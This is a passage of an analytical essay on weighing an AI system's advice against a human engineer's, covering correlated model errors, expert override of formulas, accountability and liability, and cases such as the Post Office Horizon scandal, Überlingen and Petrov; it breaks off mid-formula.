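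Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt both people and models more than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two best systems might therefore give the official two advisers that make similar mistakes. Similar errors are also a problem when one model marks another's work. The models used as judges in this study overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

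All 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. In some cases, the models agreed because the question was flawed.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both, dividing the cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by all the cases in which at least one is wrong. In the yes-or-no example, the engineer and the system would score 2/28, or 7%. If they were both wrong about 5 questions in 100 instead of 2, they would score 5/25, or 20%, and they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed, instead of 97%. If the engineer shared every one of the system's errors, they would be right only 89% of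 the time when they agreed, so the engineer's agreement would be no reassurance.

### When the engineer should overrule the system

The weights above depend on how accurate each adviser is on average, but the engineer may know something unusual about this bridge. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, described the classic example of such knowledge in a 1954 book that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Someone who knows about the leg should put the chance near zero, despite the 90% figure.

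Meehl accepted that experts can spot "broken legs", the rare facts that make a formula's prediction wrong, but he doubted that experts are more accurate overall. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies that compared experts and formulas at predicting health or human behaviour. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 64 were roughly ties. A method counted as clearly better if its lead was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%.

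In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades from test scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only one test score and the student's school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Experience made little or no difference to how experts compared with the formula.

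These results apply only partly to an AI adviser. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical if it always gave exactly the same prediction from the same data, which language models often fail to do. None of the studies was about bridges, where an expert can take measurements and apply well-tested theory.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) objects that Meehl biased the comparison toward formulas by defining "better" as better on average, which is what formulas are built to achieve. An expert who sees what is special about each case gets credit for it only through the average score. This describes Meehl's test fairly, but the official would struggle to find another one, since the engineer's confidence in an exception doesn't show that the exception is real. The department could learn more from the test by scoring the engineer's overrides separately from their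 other answers.

Experts find too many exceptions partly because a sign can be common among the system's mistakes and still be a bad reason to overrule it. Suppose an odd pattern of cracks appears on 60% of the bridges that the system gets wrong and on 20% of those it gets right. If the system gets 10 bridges in 100 wrong, the engineer will see the pattern on 6 of those 10 and on 18 of the other 90. Overruling the system on all 24 would correct 6 mistakes and create 18, reducing accuracy from 90% to 78%. Overruling it would break even only if the sign were nine times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily passes this test, but most things that strike an expert as unusual probably don't.

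Judges who decide on bail seem to make this mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges that suggests a reason for such differences. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct before trial, while the stronger judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult.

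Language models may err in the opposite direction. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested how models apply professional rules. The models missed a documented exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and invoked one without grounds in 1.3%. Both rates are low, but these exceptions were documented, and the fact that makes a particular bridge an exception might not appear in any document.

The engineer has a strong case for overruling the system if they can name a fact that the system lacked, that someone else can check, and that would change the estimate for almost any bridge. One example is that a lorry hit the main girder after the last inspection. A general feeling that this bridge is sturdier than it looks isn't enough. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also mentions data errors as a reason to let people override, and the engineer may be the only person who can see that a recorded measurement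 is impossible. In either case, the official should first get an updated estimate from the system, as Lange suggested, which may make an override unnecessary.

A department can also test whether its engineers know things the records omit. It can take pairs of old bridges with nearly identical records and check whether the engineers tended to predict a longer life for the one that lasted longer. If so, they were using information the system didn't have. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends a statistical test for such information to the actions of college advisers.

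### Sending each case to the better adviser

A department with many bridges could divide them between the system and the engineer instead of asking both about every bridge. It would sort past cases into types, compare the two advisers' records on each type, and send each new case to the adviser with the better record on that type. Machine learning researchers have developed "learning to defer", in which a program learns which cases to hand to a person.

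Suppose 80 of every 100 bridges have an ordinary design and 20 have an unusual one. The system is right about 95% of the ordinary bridges and 70% of the unusual ones, while the engineer is right about 80% of each. Their overall scores are still 90% and 80%. If the system takes the ordinary bridges and the engineer takes the unusual ones, together they will get 76 + 16 = 92 right. That is only 2 more than the system would get alone, but the engineer assesses 20 bridges instead of 100 and can spend longer on each.

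The gain depends on sorting the bridges correctly. If the department mistakes one in six ordinary bridges for unusual ones and sends them to the engineer, it will lose about 2 correct answers, which cancels out the benefit. Sorting by something objective, such as the design or the time since the last inspection, is safer than letting either adviser pick its own cases. Sorting also requires enough past cases of each type, and unusual bridges are by definition scarce.

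### How people and AI systems have done together

In most experiments, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, without applying a formula or a sorting rule. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

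The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same procedure for two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
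| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. The bird result supports this. If the errors were independent, the person or the AI would have been right on about 95% of the pictures, so people who scored 90% must usually have known which answer to choose. Always following the more accurate of the two would have scored only 81%. But with the hotel reviews, people would have done better to accept every AI answer.

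These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, and the pattern may already have been changing. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), by the same researchers, found the loss again in experiments with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The margins of error of the old and new results overlap, so this doesn't show that the problem has got worse.

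The new analysis gives some support for dividing up the work, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the new analysis, the AI's explanations were also associated with larger improvements over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in 2024. Both findings are correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

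AI agents found the studies and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis covers 420 papers, but its finding of a loss depends on only the 171 of its 1,955 results that included a test of the AI alone. It includes only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the latest models.

In over 95% of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. An official who gives the engineer the system's report and asks for a verdict would be doing the same. The losses are evidence against this arrangement when the system is the more accurate adviser. They provide little evidence about combining two separate estimates using weights fixed in advance, because few of the experiments tried that.

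## What does a human adviser's accountability add?

The official might reasonably give the engineer's estimate some extra weight because the engineer, unlike the system, can be questioned later and penalised for carelessness. Weighting the two estimates only by accuracy leaves this out.

They should not count accountability twice. If the engineer was right about 80% of past bridges while facing these penalties, that figure already reflects any care the penalties produced. Accountability is most useful as evidence when an adviser has no good track record, or when the record comes from a test in which mistakes had no consequences for the adviser.

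### What a penalty buys

Suppose the engineer could drill out samples of the concrete and have a laboratory analyse them. This check costs the engineer €2,000 and cuts the chance of a serious error from 3% to 1%. If a serious error would cost the engineer €150,000, the check saves them 2% × €150,000 = €3,000 on average, so it is worth doing. If a serious error would cost them only €50,000, the average saving is €1,000, and an engineer who cares only about money will skip the check. The check breaks even when a serious error would cost the engineer €100,000.

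The official can use this reasoning without knowing any engineering. If they know the penalty and the rough cost of the check, they can work out whether the engineer had a reason to do it, and so whether the chance of a serious error is probably closer to 1% or 3%. But some engineers would do the check anyway out of professional pride, and others would skip it out of overconfidence, so asking for the laboratory results is still better than inferring that they exist.

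The engineer will also consider how likely they are to be caught. If only half of serious errors come to light, the check saves them just €1,500 in penalties on average, which is less than it costs. This is a particular problem for long forecasts, because an engineer who says 12 years may have retired by the time anyone can prove them wrong. Insurance also weakens the penalty, unless the insurer requires the check or charges careless engineers more.

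Even a well-enforced penalty may be too small. If a serious error costs the public €1 million on average, the check is worth €20,000 to the public but only €3,000 to the engineer. The engineer would therefore refuse to pay €10,000 for an equally effective check, although the public would gain from it.

An AI developer has incentives too, since a department can cancel its contract and a scandal can drive away customers, but one bad answer about one bridge will rarely cause either. But a developer can sometimes fix a fault once for every user, while the engineer has to pay for a check on every bridge. If correcting how a system handles corrosion costs €2 million and departments use the system on 100,000 bridges, the correction costs €20 per bridge. So accountability could improve an AI system a great deal, but it is more likely to lead the developer to correct common, visible faults than a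 mistake about one unusual bridge.

### Advice that protects the adviser

A penalty can also make advice worse. Suppose a collapse would cost the engineer €150,000 and a needless closure would cost them €5,000. If p is the chance of a collapse, leaving the bridge open costs the engineer p × 150,000 on average, and closing it costs them (1 − p) × 5,000. Closing is the cheaper option for the engineer whenever p is above

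5,000 / (150,000 + 5,000) = 3.2%.

If the public would lose €100 million from a collapse and €10 million from a needless closure, the bridge should be closed only if the risk of collapse is above 10 / (100 + 10) = 9.1%. An engineer who thinks the risk is 6% will advise closing it, even though closing it costs the public an average of €9.4 million and leaving it open costs €6 million.

| Whose losses | Collapse | Needless closure | Close if the risk is above |
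|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | €100 million | €10 million | 9.1% |
| The engineer's | €150,000 | €5,000 | 3.2% |
| The engineer's, if one needless closure in five comes to light | €150,000 | €1,000 on average | 0.7% |
| The engineer's, with a larger penalty for needless closure | €150,000 | €15,000 | 9.1% |

The last row shows that the engineer's penalties can be smaller than the public's losses and still produce the right advice, as long as they are in the same ratio, in this case ten to one. That is hard to arrange in practice, because a collapse is obvious but there is no way to see how long a closed bridge would have lasted. Doctors have a similar reason to order scans that patients don't need, since a patient is much more likely to sue over a missed tumour than over an unnecessary scan.

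The engineer's estimate of 12 years is more credible because a wish to avoid blame would have pushed them toward a shorter one. It probably reflects what they believe, unless they are defending an earlier decision to pass the bridge as sound. If they had said 6 years, the official would have to wonder how much of that was caution.

The official can reduce the problem by asking the engineer for the chance of a collapse instead of a recommendation, then using the public's losses to decide. The engineer could still exaggerate the chance, but the department can compare the engineer's estimates for many other bridges with what happened to them. Officials may also worry about being blamed themselves. One who expects to lose their job over a collapse, but not over a long detour, may accept the system's 6 years out of fear of blame rather than because of the evidence.

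### When having to explain improves judgement

Psychologists have tested accountability mostly by telling people that they will have to justify their judgements to someone. In their review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that

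- has views they don't know
- wants an accurate answer
- cares about how they reached it, more than about the particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what their audience thinks can move towards its view, which is easier than examining the question. People who have already committed to an answer tend to look for arguments to defend it. If the official announces a public inquiry only after the engineer has said 12 years, the engineer may argue more persuasively for 12 without improving the estimate. The official should therefore announce the questioning before the inspection and avoid revealing which answer they hope for.

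The extra thought that accountability prompts can also make a judgment worse. In a 1989 experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted students' grades from one useful fact, the hours each student studied, and some irrelevant ones. Those who expected to justify their predictions gave more attention to the irrelevant facts. An engineer who has to respond to a 50-point AI report with 20 irrelevant points could make the same mistake, because it may feel safer to allow a little for each of the 20 than to explain why they don't matter.

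Most of these experiments used students in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An engineer who answers to a department with no money for a new bridge is in a similar position. A later review, Hall (2015), also lists harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people.

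The advice to judge people by their process may not apply to every task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports later experiments in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each clue could be weighed separately. It had no such advantage in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on another. Judging a bridge's condition is often complex in this sense, since a blocked drain matters much more if the bearings below it are already corroded.

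Accountability for results has also worked well when forecasters got regular feedback. In a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters, those who answered for their accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. The second group shared more useful knowledge. The bridge engineer won't get feedback on a 12-year forecast for years, so the official has to rely mainly on questions about method.

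An AI system can also answer questions about its method, at any hour, but its explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time an inquiry starts. A department that wants to be able to investigate later should save the full conversation, the model version and the pages the model retrieved. Saving these records makes the advice easier to examine, but it doesn't mean that anyone is penalized for carelessness.

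### Who answers for a system's advice?

If the official closes the bridge on the system's advice and the advice was wrong, someone who lost money might seek compensation from the developer of the system, the department that deployed it, or the professional who signed the assessment.

Developers usually try to put the risk on the user. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users outside Europe, users agreed not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and OpenAI capped its liability to each user at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was greater. A government department can negotiate better terms, and consumer law may override some of them. Engineering firms also limit their liability by contract, so the official would need to compare how much could be recovered under each contract before assuming that only the engineer is accountable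 for the advice.

A company that uses a chatbot to advise customers may find it harder to avoid responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims tribunal, considered a chatbot's advice to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, customers couldn't claim the reduced fare after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

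The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly given wrong information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

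The ruling shows that a company can't simply blame its chatbot, but it is weak authority for much else. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but failed to produce them, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether such terms would hold up against a consumer. Another member of the list raised that question in a message quoted by Daly. A clear warning beside the chatbot might also have made it harder for Moffatt to show that relying on it was reasonable.

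The bridge official is in a different position from Moffatt, because the department both deploys and uses the system. A ruling like this one might make the department responsible to the public for what its system tells them, but it wouldn't help the department recover anything from the developer.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive could give injured people a claim against the developer. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, and developers can't exclude this liability in their terms of use.

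The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It therefore might help a driver hurt because the system overestimated a bridge's life, but not a haulage company that lost money because the system underestimated it. This gives developers an incentive to be too cautious, though a weaker one than the engineer's.

It is also unclear whether bad advice makes a system defective, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that inaccurate advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. A developer might argue that a chatbot's answer resembles the column, while a claimant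 would reply that faulty software produced the answer. Courts have not yet settled which argument is right.

### When the professional departs from the system

A professional who uses an AI system usually still answers for the result. Under malpractice law, a doctor is liable if they harm a patient by failing to provide the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have provided. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this rule to AI recommendations. A doctor who provides standard care will generally be safe from liability, even if the system recommended something better, but one who follows unusual advice that harms the patient may be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which removes much of the benefit when the AI's recommendation is better.

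Jurors may not judge doctors in quite this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose chosen dose of a cancer drug harmed the patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. But rejecting advice to give an unusual dose did not protect doctors in a similar way.

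In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less likely to side with the patient. Participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages would probably differ in a courtroom.

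If engineers expect similar treatment, they will be reluctant to overrule an AI system. Suppose an engineer who wrongly overrules the system faces twice the penalty of one who wrongly follows it. An engineer minimising the expected penalty will then overrule the system only when more than two-thirds sure it is wrong, instead of more than half. The official would see the two advisers agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence, because some of it would come from fear of a lawsuit. This is another reason to get the engineer's estimate in writing before they see the system's.

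### Signed reports with invented sources

In 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers for breaking benefit rules. The report appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it, including invented academic works and an invented quotation from a judge, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He became suspicious when the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of.

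Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time its use of OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. The firm didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors. It refunded just over A$97,000, as CFO Dive reported, or about 22% of the original contract.

Deloitte and the department both said the corrections didn't affect the recommendations. But if changing the references doesn't change a recommendation, the references weren't a good reason to believe it. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. In Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, he says this suggests the original claim wasn't based on any particular source.

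The refund and the bad publicity didn't prevent a second case. In 2026, a Deloitte report for Western Australia on merging three universities contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). One scenario listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but totalled them as A$399 million instead of A$659 million (UA.News, *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*). Deloitte had disclosed using AI for research, summaries and proofreading, so the wrong sums may have been human mistakes. The state demanded its A$166,000 back and suspended the firm from most government work for three months (HeadTopics, *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*).

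Checking the references in either report would have cost Deloitte much less than the errors did, so the firm as a whole had good reason to do it. But the person who could have checked them may have had a deadline and expected little personal blame. A firm's accountability improves its advice only if the firm also holds the people who do the checking accountable.

Lawyers usually sign their own filings, so the incentive is more direct. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in France, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had invented, usually citations of nonexistent cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by late November 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) gave an estimate of 712 at the end of December 2025.

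Of the 50 most recent entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 28 concerned people representing themselves, who had no licence to lose, and 18 concerned lawyers. Nine of the lawyers faced a monetary penalty, with a median of $2,500. That may be too little to change behaviour by itself. If checking a brief takes five hours at $300 an hour, and skipping the check carries a 10% chance of a $2,500 fine, the lawyer spends $1,500 to avoid an average loss of $250. Most of the deterrent has to come from embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of a harsher penalty.

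The punishment can be much worse. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark lawsuit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed two more documents with false citations after the court had noticed the problem. The judge entered a default judgment and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Much of the penalty for his carelessness therefore fell on his client, who had relied on him and lost the case without a trial.

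Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a US appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi in October 2026. The judge's order had included a nonexistent decision and invented excerpts from a law. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge had called the errors clerical.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI tools, so less of it would be due to lawyers checking their work for fear of sanctions. Some of the fall may not be real, because he keeps finding older decisions. Excluding 2026 cases, his total is now 944, over 200 more than he had found by the end of 2025.

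Charlotin doesn't think 2,334 is very many, and it is tiny compared with the number of documents courts receive. The database also can't include the invented citations that lawyers caught before filing. It proves that a signature doesn't guarantee checking, but it can't show how much more lawyers check because they have to sign.

### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that holding the nearest human responsible for an automated system's failure can be unfair and can hide what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

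One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut. The light only showed that the controls had sent a signal to shut the valve. The operators misunderstood the problem and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, though it also criticised their training and the design of the control room.

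A department could put its engineers in a similar position by asking them to approve AI assessments. An engineer who has to sign 20 in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, which isn't enough to visit a bridge or redo the calculations. The official would know from the signature whom to blame, but would learn almost nothing about whether 6 years is right. The signature could also do harm, because the official may be less careful, believing an expert has checked the figure, and the developer has less reason to fix the system if someone else is held responsible for its mistakes.

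The main reply to Elish is that a signature still forces people to check. Judges in the US apply this reasoning to lawyers. The New York judge said she didn't oppose using AI for legal research, but held that even if she accepted the lawyer's whole explanation, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases he hadn't read. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. People who monitor a system for long periods often stop noticing its mistakes, but this result suggests accountability can help.

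The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different kinds of work. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, so a lawyer who files an invented one is not a crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island were, because they could not see the valve. An engineer who reviews an AI assessment falls in between, since they can open its sources and recalculate a corrosion rate but can't find out how the model arrived at 6 years.

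The official can therefore ask the engineer to sign for particular checks instead of the whole assessment. An inquiry could test the statement "I opened every source behind the 6-year estimate and measured the girder myself", and an engineer who hadn't done those things would take a risk by signing it. An engineer who signs "I have reviewed this report" commits to much less. The department should answer for the parts that nobody had the time or means to check, because it chose the system and set the engineer's workload.

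## How have institutions chosen between a person's word and a machine's?

Some institutions decide in advance whom to believe when a person and a machine disagree. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, a rule that helped send innocent people to prison. Airline pilots must obey a collision warning even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite, but that rule became clear only after a crew obeyed a controller instead and died. Before a department sets a standing rule for its engineers and its AI system, it needs to know why the courts' rule failed and the pilots' rule works.

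### The Post Office and its accounting software

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if the till held less, the sub-postmaster usually had to make up the difference. Many insisted they had taken nothing. The Post Office believed the software and prosecuted them. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, and some went to prison or took their own lives.

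The sub-postmasters were right. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly produced false shortfalls. At Dalmellington in Scotland, for example, a screen failed to clear after someone entered an £8,000 cash delivery. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared £24,000 short. In May 2024 the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions, as Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

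A change in the law had made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, anyone using a computer's output as evidence had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault couldn't have affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that this requirement "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it. Since then, courts have presumed that the computer was working correctly when it produced the output. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

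In theory, a defendant needs only evidence that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, while a sub-postmaster saw only a screen and a till. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for Horizon's records, but the Post Office didn't disclose what it and Fujitsu knew about the errors. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

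The error records became public only because about 550 sub-postmasters sued together. A single defendant could not have matched the Post Office, which, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, spent more than £100 million trying to stop the group from proving that Horizon was at fault.

The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software is right 99.9% of the time. It will get 120 balances wrong a year. If each of those errors looks like missing money, and thefts cause another 120 shortfalls, then half of all reported shortfalls are false. A court sees only the balances that show a shortfall, so 99.9% is the wrong figure for it to start from.

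Convictions then hid the problem because each one looked like further evidence that the Horizon software worked, even though the presumption that it worked had helped to produce those convictions. After the Misra verdict, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped it would dissuade other defendants from blaming Horizon.

Reform has been slow. A minister in the previous government resisted removing the presumption, arguing partly that the Post Office's lawyers and managers had failed in their professional duties. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, replied that the presumption had made those failures easier, according to the debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2024). In January 2025 the new government asked for evidence on whether to change the law. It didn't want to bring back the old requirement unchanged, since that could now cover every text message. It suggested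 limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device merely records, such as photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, though a breathalyser also calculates its result.

In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to add a clause to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the legal presumption on computer evidence and required a fair opportunity to challenge such evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). On 10 March, Lord Beamish complained that the government's position still left the "absurdity" in place, and asked the minister to pursue the matter through the criminal and civil procedure rules (Parallel Parliament). Lord Stockwood, a business minister, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay, *UK minister hints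 at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). The measures the government announced on 21 October 2026 cover compensation and an investigation of older software, but not the presumption (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*).

### Two aircraft over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to come too close, their systems coordinate, and a recorded voice tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

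A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled his main phone lines and part of his warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept descending, and the controller repeated his instruction. The DHL crew followed the TCAS command. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

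TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, was right, but the controller's instruction might also have worked if the other plane had stayed level at about 36,000 feet. The Russian jet was at about 34,900 feet when they collided, so it would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other in 2001 after their crews split in the same way.

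German accident investigators blamed the rules as well as the people in their 2004 report. International guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Russian jet's flight manual treated the system as an addition to the controller's instructions. In November 2003 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller says the opposite, and must never manoeuvre against it, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must stop directing its flight path until the danger has passed.

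This rule suits the task unusually well. TCAS only tells pilots whether to climb or descend, and engineers have tested its logic on huge numbers of simulated encounters. It gets data directly from the other aircraft, while a controller has to notice the conflict on a radar screen and explain it over the radio. The pilots have no time to work out who is right. Because the two aircraft's systems coordinate, the rule also lets each crew know what the other will do.

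Even so, engineers later had to revise the software so that it would reverse its commands more readily when one aircraft wasn't complying. There are also exceptions when a pilot receives a more urgent warning, such as one about hitting the ground.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

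Petrov knew things about war that the system's designers hadn't built into it. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew the system was new, and he had doubts about it. Operators watching the satellite's images couldn't see a launch, and ground radar showed nothing, though it was too early for radar to detect a missile. He still thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false.

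Bayes' rule shows how much the number five should have mattered:

odds of an attack after the warning = odds before × P(this warning if there is an attack) / P(this warning if there isn't).

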